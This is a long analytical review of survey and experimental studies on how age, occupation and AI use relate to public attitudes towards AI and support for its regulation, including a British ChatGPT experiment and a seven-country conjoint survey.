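Humlum and Vestergaard then compared people within each occupation. For each additional ten years of age, people were 7 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work. At that rate, a 60-year-old accountant would be about 25 points less likely to have used it than a 25-year-old accountant. Also adjusting for workplace, tasks, experience, earnings, wealth and sex reduced the difference to 4.8 points per decade, or about 17 points between the two accountants.

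The smaller figure understates the difference between a typical 25-year-old and a typical 60-year-old colleague because it holds experience constant. Older workers usually have more years of experience in their occupation, and people with more experience also used ChatGPT less.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found a larger difference in South Korea. They surveyed 5,512 workers from an online panel in May and June 2025, and 52% had used generative AI for work. They too accounted for occupation, as well as industry, education, income and experience.

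| Study | What it held constant | Comparison | Difference in use at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* | Nothing | Workers up to 45 and those 46 and over | 14 points |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Occupation | Workers ten years apart | 7 points |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Occupation, workplace, tasks and personal characteristics | Workers ten years apart | 4.8 points |
| Suh and Oh | Occupation, industry, education and other characteristics | Workers in their 20s and their 50s | 31.6 points |

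The Korean gap is 31.6 points over roughly 30 years of age, while the first Danish estimate implies a gap of 21 points over the same range. The Korean survey is more recent, so the within-job gap had not disappeared by 2025. However, workers in their 60s used AI about as much as those in their 50s, so the decline with age may level off in the years before retirement, perhaps because people who keep working at that age are unusually adaptable.

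The 14-point gap in *Mind the Gap* is a raw difference, so it could reflect occupation as well as age. But its two age groups are probably a little over 20 years apart on average, and the Danish estimate of 7 points per decade would produce a gap of about 14 points from age alone. This is only a rough check, because the Danish study covered exposed occupations in an earlier period. Still, it suggests that occupation is not the main reason younger workers use AI more. Occupation can strongly affect who uses AI but explain little of the age gap if younger and older workers have a similar mix of jobs.

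Age is also a smaller division among workers than education. In the *Mind the Gap* surveys, graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI. In the Danish study, women were 16 points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, as large a difference as between workers 23 years apart in age. *Mind the Gap* found a difference of only 4 points between men and women, but its surveys were more recent and covered all occupations.

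The reasons older workers use AI less are harder to establish. Danish workers of all ages named employers' restrictions and a need for training as the main obstacles. Humlum and Vestergaard also told some workers, chosen at random, how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This did not change how much those workers used it, so telling people that AI is useful may do little to close the gap. Some older workers also limit their use by choice. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professionals in India, with an average age of 57, who used AI for some tasks but protected the parts of their work that relied on their experience.

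### Public sector workers

Public sector workers matter especially for oversight because some of them buy AI systems, run them or supervise their use. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 from the United Kingdom, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries.

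The study's main figures cover generative AI, AI systems that support decisions, and AI systems that recognise things such as faces. They also count people who had used AI at work but stopped.

| Share who had used AI at work | Any of the three kinds | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 84% | 77% |
| Over 60 | 66% | 56% |
| Technology and digital services | 93% | 88% |
| Social welfare and housing | 53% | 49% |
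| Supervisors | 84% | 77% |
| Non-supervisors | 68% | 62% |

AI use varied about twice as much between professions as between age groups. The age gap may partly reflect differences between countries, because age and country were correlated in this sample. Among South African respondents, 52% were under 30 and 91% had used AI, compared with 12% and 61% of British respondents.

If everyone had used AI at the average rate for their region, whatever their age, about 80% of those under 30 and 70% of those over 60 would have used it. The mix of regions alone would therefore account for about 10 of the 18 points between the groups' actual rates of 84% and 66%. That probably overstates the effect of region, since South Africa's average is high partly because its respondents were young. Esnaashari and colleagues report that regressions that included location supported their comparisons, but the unadjusted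 18-point gap is not a measure of the effect of age alone.

Supervisors' higher use is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the people in charge are at least as familiar with AI as their staff. But the survey counted people who supervise other workers, and few of them may be responsible for choosing or checking AI systems.

Much of officials' experience with AI comes from tools they chose themselves. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Across the whole sample, more than 70% of generative AI users wrote emails with it. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot learns something about its mistakes, but not how to test a system that ranks benefit claims or what to require in the supplier's contract.

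Only 8% of British officials surveyed said they were aware of their government's framework for generative AI, published about a year earlier. The true share may be even lower, since 9% of American respondents also said they knew of the British framework.

The low figure for social welfare and housing matters because errors there can leave people without an income or a home. Nearly 70% of respondents in that field were concerned about bias in AI systems, compared with about half of those in technology. A government that asked only its most experienced AI users to assess a welfare system would therefore hear from the staff who worry least about bias. The assessment also needs caseworkers, who know less about AI but more about the people whose claims it might get wrong.

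These percentages are not reliable estimates for public sector workers as a whole. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited an opt-in sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not reweight the results, so the percentages probably overstate AI use. The survey was in English even in countries such as Poland and Italy. Only 125 respondents were over 60, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The survey did not separately identify officials who buy or oversee AI, and it was not a survey of elected legislators.

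Three-quarters of respondents who used AI were optimistic about it in their field of work, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Esnaashari and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether using AI caused the optimism.

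## A British experiment on whether using AI changes opinions

AI users are usually more hopeful about AI than non-users, as surveys of the American public and of public sector workers found. But unequal use distorts public opinion only if using AI would change non-users' minds. In 2023, three researchers tested whether using AI changes opinions by randomly choosing who would use ChatGPT.

### Why users and non-users differ to begin with

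People who already like AI are more likely to try it. The Danish study *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* surveyed 5,899 people about AI in health care in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in 2024. Of those who had tried ChatGPT by 2024, 62% had said in 2022 that the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of those who had not tried it.

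Political trust could also make people both use AI and approve of it. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, followed 8,806 people in six European countries and found that those with more political trust, especially in the EU, had more positive attitudes to AI. If trusting people are also more willing to try a chatbot, users will have more favourable views of AI than non-users even if using it changes nobody's mind.

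Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and education, but not for unmeasured ones. Random assignment avoids this problem because two large groups formed at random should hold similar views at the start. If their views differ afterwards, the likely reason is what the researchers asked each group to do.

### How the experiment worked

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through the polling company YouGov. They could not build ChatGPT into the survey, so every participant needed to have an account already. Of the 34,211 people YouGov asked that spring, only 16% had their own account and 82% had never used ChatGPT.

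The participants were not typical of the public. About two-thirds were men, and nearly four in five had a degree. However, only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account.

Haslberger and colleagues encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and told the other 537 to manage without it. The tasks were:

1. Improve a harsh, badly spelled email about a dispute at work.
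2. Assess how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, which took opposing views of a universal basic income.
3. Answer three questions about a complex text, adapted from a practice test for admission to American law schools.

Participants then answered questions about their own job prospects, AI in general, social policy and their political position. The median participant took about 28 minutes to complete the whole survey.

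### What changed

Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues registered their predictions that using AI would make people more afraid of losing their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of the welfare state. The first two predictions were wrong.

| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or other technology will replace my job | 19% | 16% | −3 (could be chance) |
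| I will lose my job because others are better with technology | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +9 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% | +8 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10 |

The four differences in general attitudes each have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true effect on support for government limits could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. Most people in the ChatGPT group still wanted limits.

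The evidence for the third prediction was stronger. Support for government-funded training was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale in the ChatGPT group. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed rose by less, and those increases could more easily be due to chance. Participants in the ChatGPT group also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10, though perhaps only to be consistent with the answers they had just given on social policy.

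Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who felt safe from AI were still concerned about others it might harm. They had not registered this explanation in advance, and the participants' written answers fit it only partly. When asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, people who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less than the others about job losses and help for displaced workers, and slightly more about the limitations of AI. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), is more cautious. It no longer describes the sample as near-representative, and the only social policies it mentions are those that help people adapt or find work.

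### Differences by age and occupation

Haslberger and colleagues compared participants aged up to 45 with older ones. Using ChatGPT reduced support for government limits by about 8 or 9 points in both groups, and none of the differences in general attitudes to AI was statistically significant. But the sample was too small to rule out differences between the age groups. For support for limits, the margin of error on the difference was about 14 points, so the experiment could have missed a large one.

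The one clear age difference was in social policy. Using ChatGPT increased younger participants' support for guaranteed jobs but not older participants'.

Occupation made more difference to people's starting opinions than to how they responded to using ChatGPT. In the group without ChatGPT, professionals and managers were 13 points more likely than other workers to expect to benefit from AI, and 14 points less likely to see it as a serious threat to humanity. Both gaps are larger than the average effect of using ChatGPT. Using it reduced the sense of threat by 16 points among other workers and 6 among professionals and managers, but the difference between the two groups was within the margin of error. But the move to the left came almost entirely from the other workers.

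These results cannot show how retired people, who have the least experience with AI, would respond. Even the older participants had all opened a ChatGPT account within months of its release, so they were probably keener on technology than most people their age.

### What one session can show

The experiment is good early evidence that using AI can change opinions about it, but it does not show that the new opinions are better informed. People learn very little about whether AI threatens humanity by using it to tidy an email, yet opinions changed most on that question. People who have never used AI may be too worried, or half an hour with a helpful tool may make people too relaxed.

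It is also unclear why participants felt reassured. Most of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful, which may have made them more hopeful. But they also wrote more about AI's limitations, so some may have felt safer because it was less impressive than they had feared. In that case, a more capable system could have the opposite effect. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that the researchers expect that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more, and that they plan to study this further.

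The effect would also have to last to matter for democratic oversight, and participants answered the questions straight after the tasks. Some may also have guessed that researchers who had just encouraged them to use ChatGPT would welcome favourable answers.

Even taken at face value, the effect is too small for unequal AI use to distort opinion much between age groups. If enough older Americans started using chatbots to close the 43-point age gap in Pew's 2026 survey, and each became 8 points less likely to support limits on AI, support for limits in the older group would fall by less than 4 points. If the effect were at the top of the margin of error, support would fall by about 6 points.

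### Evidence from longer use

Later studies have followed people for longer, but none repeats the British test of policy opinions. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial that assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, while others discussed impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences between turning to AI and turning to a human being, even when they had not chosen that support. But someone may come to prefer a chatbot's company without changing their mind about regulation.

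The Danish study covers two years and an older population, with an average age of about 65. Some participants were unsure in 2022 whether AI's benefits in health care outweighed its risks. By 2024, 29% of those in this group who had since tried ChatGPT saw net benefits, compared with 14% of those who had not. People who already had an opinion showed no such shift towards either benefits or risks, though those who tried ChatGPT were less likely to become unsure.

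This suggests that experience mainly affects people who are undecided. That would matter for the age gap, because older Americans are more often unsure about AI. However, the Danish participants chose for themselves whether to try ChatGPT. Those who did may have been more curious or have read more good news about AI. Nearly half the participants also had diabetes, because the study grew out of a diabetes survey.

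### Does knowledge bring acceptance?

The idea that using AI makes people more favourable towards it resembles an older theory about science and the public, which its critics call the deficit model. According to this theory, people distrust a new technology because they know too little about it, so teaching them more will make them accept it.

Michael Horowitz and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2018 and 2020, before chatbots were in common use, about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) summarises the results: people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support and use these systems, except for autonomous weapons. This seemed to fit the idea that using AI makes people more favourable to it. But, as with any comparison of users and non-users, enthusiasm for technology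 may have come first and led people to learn about AI.

In 2009, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment on opinions about nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. They gave some of their more than 1,800 American participants a short, balanced text about the technology's possible benefits and risks, and gave the rest no such information. People with different values held similar views if they had not received the text. Among those given the text, people who favoured individual freedom and established hierarchies tended to see more benefit, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to see more risk.

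Kahan and colleagues also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, as the deficit model predicts, but giving people information did not make them more favourable overall. They concluded that people who liked technology had sought out the knowledge. If people respond to information about AI in the same way, a public that knows more about it could become more divided without becoming more supportive.

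Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who understood AI less were more open to using it, which challenges the deficit model more directly. Other people they surveyed had expected the opposite. People's views on how capable or ethical AI is did not explain the result.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. The British participants experienced what ChatGPT could do for them, whereas Tully and colleagues studied people's understanding of AI. Openness to using AI is also a poor predictor of policy opinions, since a person can enjoy a chatbot and still want strict rules for the company that makes it.

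### How reading about AI differs from using it

Most people also learn about AI from the news. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how people respond to such news in an experiment with 1,491 American adults from a probability panel in March and April 2024. Each person read three short texts, either all about AI or all about other scientific advances, and rated their trust in each advance.

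| Field | AI text | Other scientific text | Trust in AI advance compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the models behind ChatGPT can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations lower |
| Dating | Companion chatbots | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 standard deviations lower |

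The gap was very large for dating and fairly small for medicine. People over 60 showed a larger gap than younger people in language and dating, but not clearly in medicine.

The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether reading about AI raised or lowered trust. It shows only that people trusted the AI advances less than the other ones. The paired advances also differed in ways besides whether they involved AI. For example, a companion chatbot is a product that some people find disturbing in itself, whereas a finding about how babies learn requires nothing of the reader.

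The results still count against a simple deficit model. How well people felt they understood each advance accounted statistically for only about 10% of the trust gap in dating, 7% in language and 1% in medicine. Fear, excitement and the expected benefit to humanity generally mattered more. People rated their own understanding, though, and a test of knowledge might have given a different result.

People learn different things from using AI than from reading about it. By using a tool, they find out whether it helps with their own work and can catch some of its mistakes, but they learn nothing about a cancer test or a system that screens job applicants. They can learn about those by reading, though they have to rely on the journalist's choice of facts. Members of citizens' panels also discuss what they have learned.

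Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv compared information with another kind of experience, having an algorithm make decisions about one's work. In 2023 they hired about 1,500 American online workers and told some that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a person had. They also varied what the workers read. Having an algorithm assign their work made people less satisfied and less diligent, but it did not change their support for using AI in public policy.

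Reading experts' comments about AI did change workers' opinions, and the effect was still there several days later. For example, positive comments made workers 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and negative comments made them 8 points less likely. As King's College London reported in 2026, Margalit and Raviv concluded that citizens are open to learning about AI and revising their views.

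Workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, information drove people further apart. But Margalit and Raviv grouped people by their earlier opinions of AI instead of their broader values, and at the time Democrats and Republicans held similar views on it. They warn that workers may not stay this open to new information if AI becomes a partisan issue.

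### More familiarity, less approval

Americans have become more familiar with AI but more negative about it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its survey with Bentley University, reports that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The rise was largest among adults under 30, and Pew also found growing pessimism in this group.

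In 2023, 40% thought AI did more harm than good. Opinion improved over the next two years, then returned to the 2023 level in 2026. Growing familiarity alone can hardly explain both changes. The question about knowledge also measures how confident people are in what they know, so the answers are weak evidence that people disliked AI more as they learned more about it.

A trend also has no comparison group. Everyone in the country heard the same news about AI, and the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Nobody can observe what Americans would have thought in 2026 if they had heard the same news but not become more familiar with AI.

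The same problem affects research on the months after ChatGPT appeared. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" to use AI in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%. ChatGPT's launch came between the two surveys, but so did a surge in news coverage and political debate about AI.

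National opinion of AI could become more negative even if using AI makes people more favourable. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat. If another tenth of the population started using it and reacted the same way, the national share who see AI as a serious threat would fall by only one point, and bad news could easily outweigh that. Something similar may have happened in Denmark. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of participants who saw net benefits from AI in health care fell from 40% to 35%, but opinion changed less among those who had tried ChatGPT.

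## A seven-country survey of who wants AI regulated

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they wanted governments to do about AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for regulation was higher among older people, but also among people with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of AI. The survey did not cover whether people used AI, but two American surveys from 2026 did, and they found that even heavy users mostly wanted more regulation.

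### Choosing between proposals

Respondents first rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. But people who want to slow AI down and people who want rules that help companies build it faster could both agree with that statement.

Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. One pair of proposals looked like this:

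| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its authors would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would apply at the | national level | international level |

One choice isn't enough to tell whether someone who picks Proposal 1 cares about safety, trusts governments more than companies, or dislikes international rules. But each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals across all respondents. The features varied at random, so the proposals aimed at safety had nearly the same mix of other features as those aimed at innovation. If people chose the safety proposals more often, it must have been because of their purpose.

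Respondents chose roughly 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of about 12 percentage points. They preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each.

When respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety more often than the 12-point gap suggests. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. But they did not feel strongly about it. When they rated each proposal separately from 1 to 7, safety added only 0.22 points, and even the less popular features had average ratings on the supportive side of the scale.

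The countries differed a great deal. The table's last three columns give the preference in percentage points, and an asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| | Agree that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0* |
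| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 4.77 | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they had no clear preference for safety. Above all, they wanted the government, not companies, to write the rules. Strong agreement that AI requires regulation therefore doesn't mean that people want caution.

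The American figure is consistent with a Rutgers poll that used a different method. Asked to choose, 59% of Americans in that poll wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, so 70% of those who took a side favored strict rules. In the conjoint experiment, Americans who faced a direct choice picked safety about 65% of the time.

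Lundgren and Tallberg also used the results to predict support for whole packages of rules. The most popular was international safety rules written by governments, which they compare to the European Union's AI Act. Respondents had a predicted 59% chance of choosing it. The least popular, at 41%, was national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, which they consider close to the current American approach. If they are right, American policy has not followed American opinion, which limits how far any distortion in public opinion could have shaped that policy.

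### Age, education and occupation

Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how much each characteristic adds to agreement that AI requires regulation when the others stay the same, measured in points on the seven-point scale.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–49 | Aged 18–34 | +0.181 |
| Aged 50–64 | Aged 18–34 | +0.445 |
| Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–34 | +0.601 |
| High education | Low education | +0.661 |
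| High income | Low income | +0.623 |
| High AI knowledge | Low AI knowledge | +0.257 |
| Sees AI more as a risk | Sees AI more as an opportunity | +0.634 |
| Professional or manager | Not in the labour force | −0.084 |
| Skilled non-manual worker | Not in the labour force | −0.006 |
| Manual worker | Not in the labour force | −0.085 |

The differences by occupation are well within the margin of error, but all the others are too large to be easily explained by chance. For people aged 65 and over, the margin of error is about 0.15 points either way.

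The age pattern fits the argument from unequal use, since older people use AI least and support regulation most. But graduates use AI more than other people, and in this survey people with more education supported regulation more. Inexperience with AI is therefore unlikely to explain both results. The age pattern also isn't simply due to older people finding AI more frightening, because the model holds perceived risk constant.

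Professionals and manual workers gave almost identical answers once the model controlled for education and income, which account for much of the difference between the two groups. By the model's estimates, a manager with high education and a high income would score about 1.3 points above a manual worker with low education and a low income, with nearly all of that gap coming from education and income. An office job therefore adds little by itself, but office and manual workers may still want different amounts of regulation.

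Respondents counted as having "high AI knowledge" if they answered three multiple-choice questions correctly, identifying face recognition as an application of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. About 23% did. The questions test knowledge of AI, but someone who reads the news could easily pass without ever having used a chatbot. In the conjoint experiment, people with high and low scores had similar preferences for safety over innovation, but the more knowledgeable group supported government authority more strongly.

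The survey firm, Dynata, recruited an opt-in sample online and set quotas for age, sex and education. The older respondents were therefore all internet users, and people with little schooling were scarce. In the United Kingdom, only 3% of respondents were in the lowest education group. Reweighting made some of their answers count about 16 times as much as the average answer, so estimates for that group are unstable. Across the whole sample, 39% of respondents failed a question meant to catch careless reading, but leaving them out barely changed the conjoint results.

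### Elite and other respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had a high income and held a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who met none of these criteria. Elite respondents' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

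This can be consistent with the finding that education and income go with more support for regulation, because a well-paid professional may want the government to regulate AI in a way that helps the industry grow. Legislators and senior officials usually belong to the elite group as defined here. If they share its priorities, they may regulate AI with less concern for safety than most of the public would like.

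The comparison pools all seven countries, however, which may explain part of the gap. In India 48% of respondents counted as high-income, and in China 35%, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains a large share of Indian and Chinese respondents, who had the weakest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government authority, so both elite results resemble the Chinese ones. If half of the elite group lived in China or India, but only a fifth of the other group did, that alone would produce a gap of about 4 points in the preference for safety, even if elite and other respondents agreed within every country. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

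### AI use and regulation in the United States

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans about both AI use and regulation. It surveyed 1,330 citizens from a probability sample between February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Annenberg's topline report groups respondents by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Heavy users had done so many times or almost every day, and light users less often. This measure is broader than chatbot use, since some people may have counted search summaries.

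| Percentage who said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65 | 68 |
| Non-users | 67 | 71 |
| Light users | 70 | 70 |
| Heavy users | 60 | 63 |
| Aged 18–29 | 70 | 74 |
| Aged 30–49 | 57 | 64 |
| Aged 50–64 | 65 | 67 |
| Aged 65 and over | 73 | 70 |

In the summer, heavy users were 8 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, given the sample sizes. The gap between parties was much clearer, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

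On balance, heavy users and non-users wanted more regulation about equally. Subtracting the share who said the government had done "too much" from the share who said "too little" gives 57 points for heavy users and 58 for non-users. Only 6% of heavy users said "too much", compared with 13% of non-users, and heavy users more often said the government had done about the right amount.

The same people differed far more in what they expected from AI. In the summer, 54% of non-users expected it to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. That difference remained after accounting for party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The two groups answered more concrete questions similarly. About 69% of heavy users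 and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm privacy, 57% and 58% expected it to harm employment, and 60% and 64% opposed new data centres in their area.

Many optimists also wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, found that 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive wanted more regulation, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative.

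Non-users stood out most on the question of who should regulate AI. In the spring, 42% of them were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, compared with 28% of heavy users. This is better evidence of a problem for oversight than anything in the table, because people with no view on who should act will find it harder to hold anyone responsible. However, a lack of interest in public affairs may explain both why some people avoid AI and why they have no opinion on federal powers.

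Support for more regulation did not rise or fall steadily with age in these surveys. People aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to want more regulation both times, and they included the most heavy users. But adults under 30 were more likely than people over 50 to use AI heavily, and they were still more likely than average to want more regulation.

The contrast with the seven-country survey comes partly from the questions. Whether AI "requires regulation" is a question of principle, but whether the government has done "too little" also depends on what people think it has already done. A seven-point scale also measures how strongly people feel. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June that about 89% of American adults supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Strong support was 63% among those aged 65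 and over and 47% among those under 30. Young and old may largely agree that rules are needed, with older people holding the view more firmly.

### Estimating what an informed public would want

If some people know little about AI, one could try to calculate what the public would want if everybody knew more. Political scientists have done this for politics in general. Larry Bartels applied the idea to American presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes Althaus's method, which works as follows:

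1. A survey asks people for their opinions and their personal details, such as age, income, education, occupation and party. It also tests their political knowledge, for example by asking who holds certain offices or which party controls Congress.
2. A statistical model estimates how the chance of holding an opinion depends on a person's test score and personal details.
3. The researcher raises everyone's test score to the maximum in the data and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then predicts what each person would have answered.
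4. The average of these predictions is the estimate of informed opinion. Subtracting actual opinion from it gives the "information effect".

The method predicts what each person would think if fully informed by looking at well-informed people in the same demographic group, not the best-informed people overall, who tend to be richer and better educated than average. Suppose that among retired women without a degree, 60% of those with low scores support a policy but only 45% of those with top scores do. The model would predict that a low-scoring woman in this group would have a 45% chance of supporting it if she were fully informed, whatever well-informed young men think.

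Althaus found that informed opinion differed from actual opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Bartels estimated that sitting presidents' parties did almost 5 points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have with fully informed voters, but that the same candidate would have won in all six elections studied.

The estimates depend on which personal details the model holds constant. Ahlstrom-Vij used the method on the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, with survey data that included six knowledge questions. In the sample, 49.4% had voted to remain. The estimated share with full information was 54.5% in the main model, 55.7% in a model that left out party and union membership, and 51.9% in one that also held authoritarian attitudes constant. All three models raise the remain share, but the largest increase is two and a half times the smallest.

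### A simple version for AI use

A simpler calculation needs only published percentages. Let *u* be the share of the public who use AI, *s₁* the share of users who support a policy, and *s₀* the share of everyone else who support it. Total support is then

*u s₁* + (1 − *u*) *s₀*.

If everyone came to think as users do, total support would be *s₁*. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the change:

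(1 − *u*)(*s₁* − *s₀*).

The change is the share of non-users multiplied by the difference in opinion between users and non-users. It therefore shrinks as AI use spreads, and it cannot exceed the share of non-users.

In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% of adults were non-users, 45% were light users and 34% were heavy users. Among light and heavy users combined, 67% wanted more regulation, compared with 71% of non-users. Counting only users instead of all adults therefore changes support for more regulation by 0.21 × (67 − 71), a fall of 0.8 points. An alternative definition counts only heavy users as users and groups light users with non-users.

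| June–July 2026 | *u* | *s₁* | *s₀* | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little, if all thought as users do | 79% | 67.0% | 71.0% | −0.8 |
| Government has done too little, if all thought as heavy users do | 34% | 63.0% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| AI's impact will be negative, if all thought as users do | 79% | 35.3% | 54.0% | −3.9 |
| AI's impact will be negative, if all thought as heavy users do | 34% | 29.0% | 44.5% | −10.2 |

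Even if everyone thought as heavy users do, 63% of Americans would still say the government had done too little. The spring figures give similar results: that share would fall by about 0.3 points if everyone thought as users do and by about 5 points if everyone thought as heavy users do. People's general mood about AI would change more, but that has less effect on policy if they want the rules anyway.

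The effect on differences between age groups would be smaller still. In the summer, 34% of people aged 65 and over did not use AI, compared with 15% of those under 30. If users at every age were 4 points less likely than non-users to want more regulation, and non-users adopted users' views, support would fall by 1.4 points in the older group and 0.6 points in the younger one. Unequal AI use would therefore account for less than one point of any difference between the two groups.

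### Where the method can go wrong

The calculation treats the whole difference between users and non-users as an effect of use, although the difference may have existed beforehand. It also does not control for age, income and other personal details. A fuller model like Althaus's would, but its estimates would be less reliable for older Americans, the group that matters most here. Only about one in five Americans aged 65 and over in the summer survey, some 60 people, was a heavy user. The model would have to use their answers to represent everyone else their age, including people who have avoided computers all their lives.

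A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends partly on who counts as informed. The calculation above counts people who use AI, and implies that a better-informed public would want slightly less regulation. Another option is to count people who got all three questions right on Lundgren and Tallberg's test. They scored 0.257 points higher on support for regulation than the roughly 77% of respondents who did not. If everyone moved up to their level, average support would rise by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, so a better-informed public would want slightly more regulation. Both effects are small, and the two surveys also differ in other ways. Still, there is little reason to prefer the definition based on use, since Rutgers found daily users no better than the public at judging statements about AI.

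Differences in interests are even harder to handle. Two women of 45 might have the same education and income and both work in offices, but one uses AI every day to write reports, while the other answers calls for a company that is replacing its call centre with AI. The second woman may understand the technology perfectly well and still want stricter rules. If a model predicts her "informed" opinion from the first woman's answer, it leaves out her interest in keeping her job, and the resulting difference is mistaken for an effect of information. In reply to a similar objection, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that holding income, race and other details constant preserves what people have learned from their own lives. That works only if the survey records the relevant details, and the standard details do not include whether an employer is about to automate someone's work.

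This would matter even more if the estimates decided elections. Ahlstrom-Vij tentatively proposes using voters' simulated informed preferences instead of their actual votes. The philosopher David Estlund has objected to giving educated people extra votes, arguing that they may share biases that come from wealth or privilege. A simulation based on AI use would face a similar objection, since heavy users may share an interest in cheap and lightly regulated AI.

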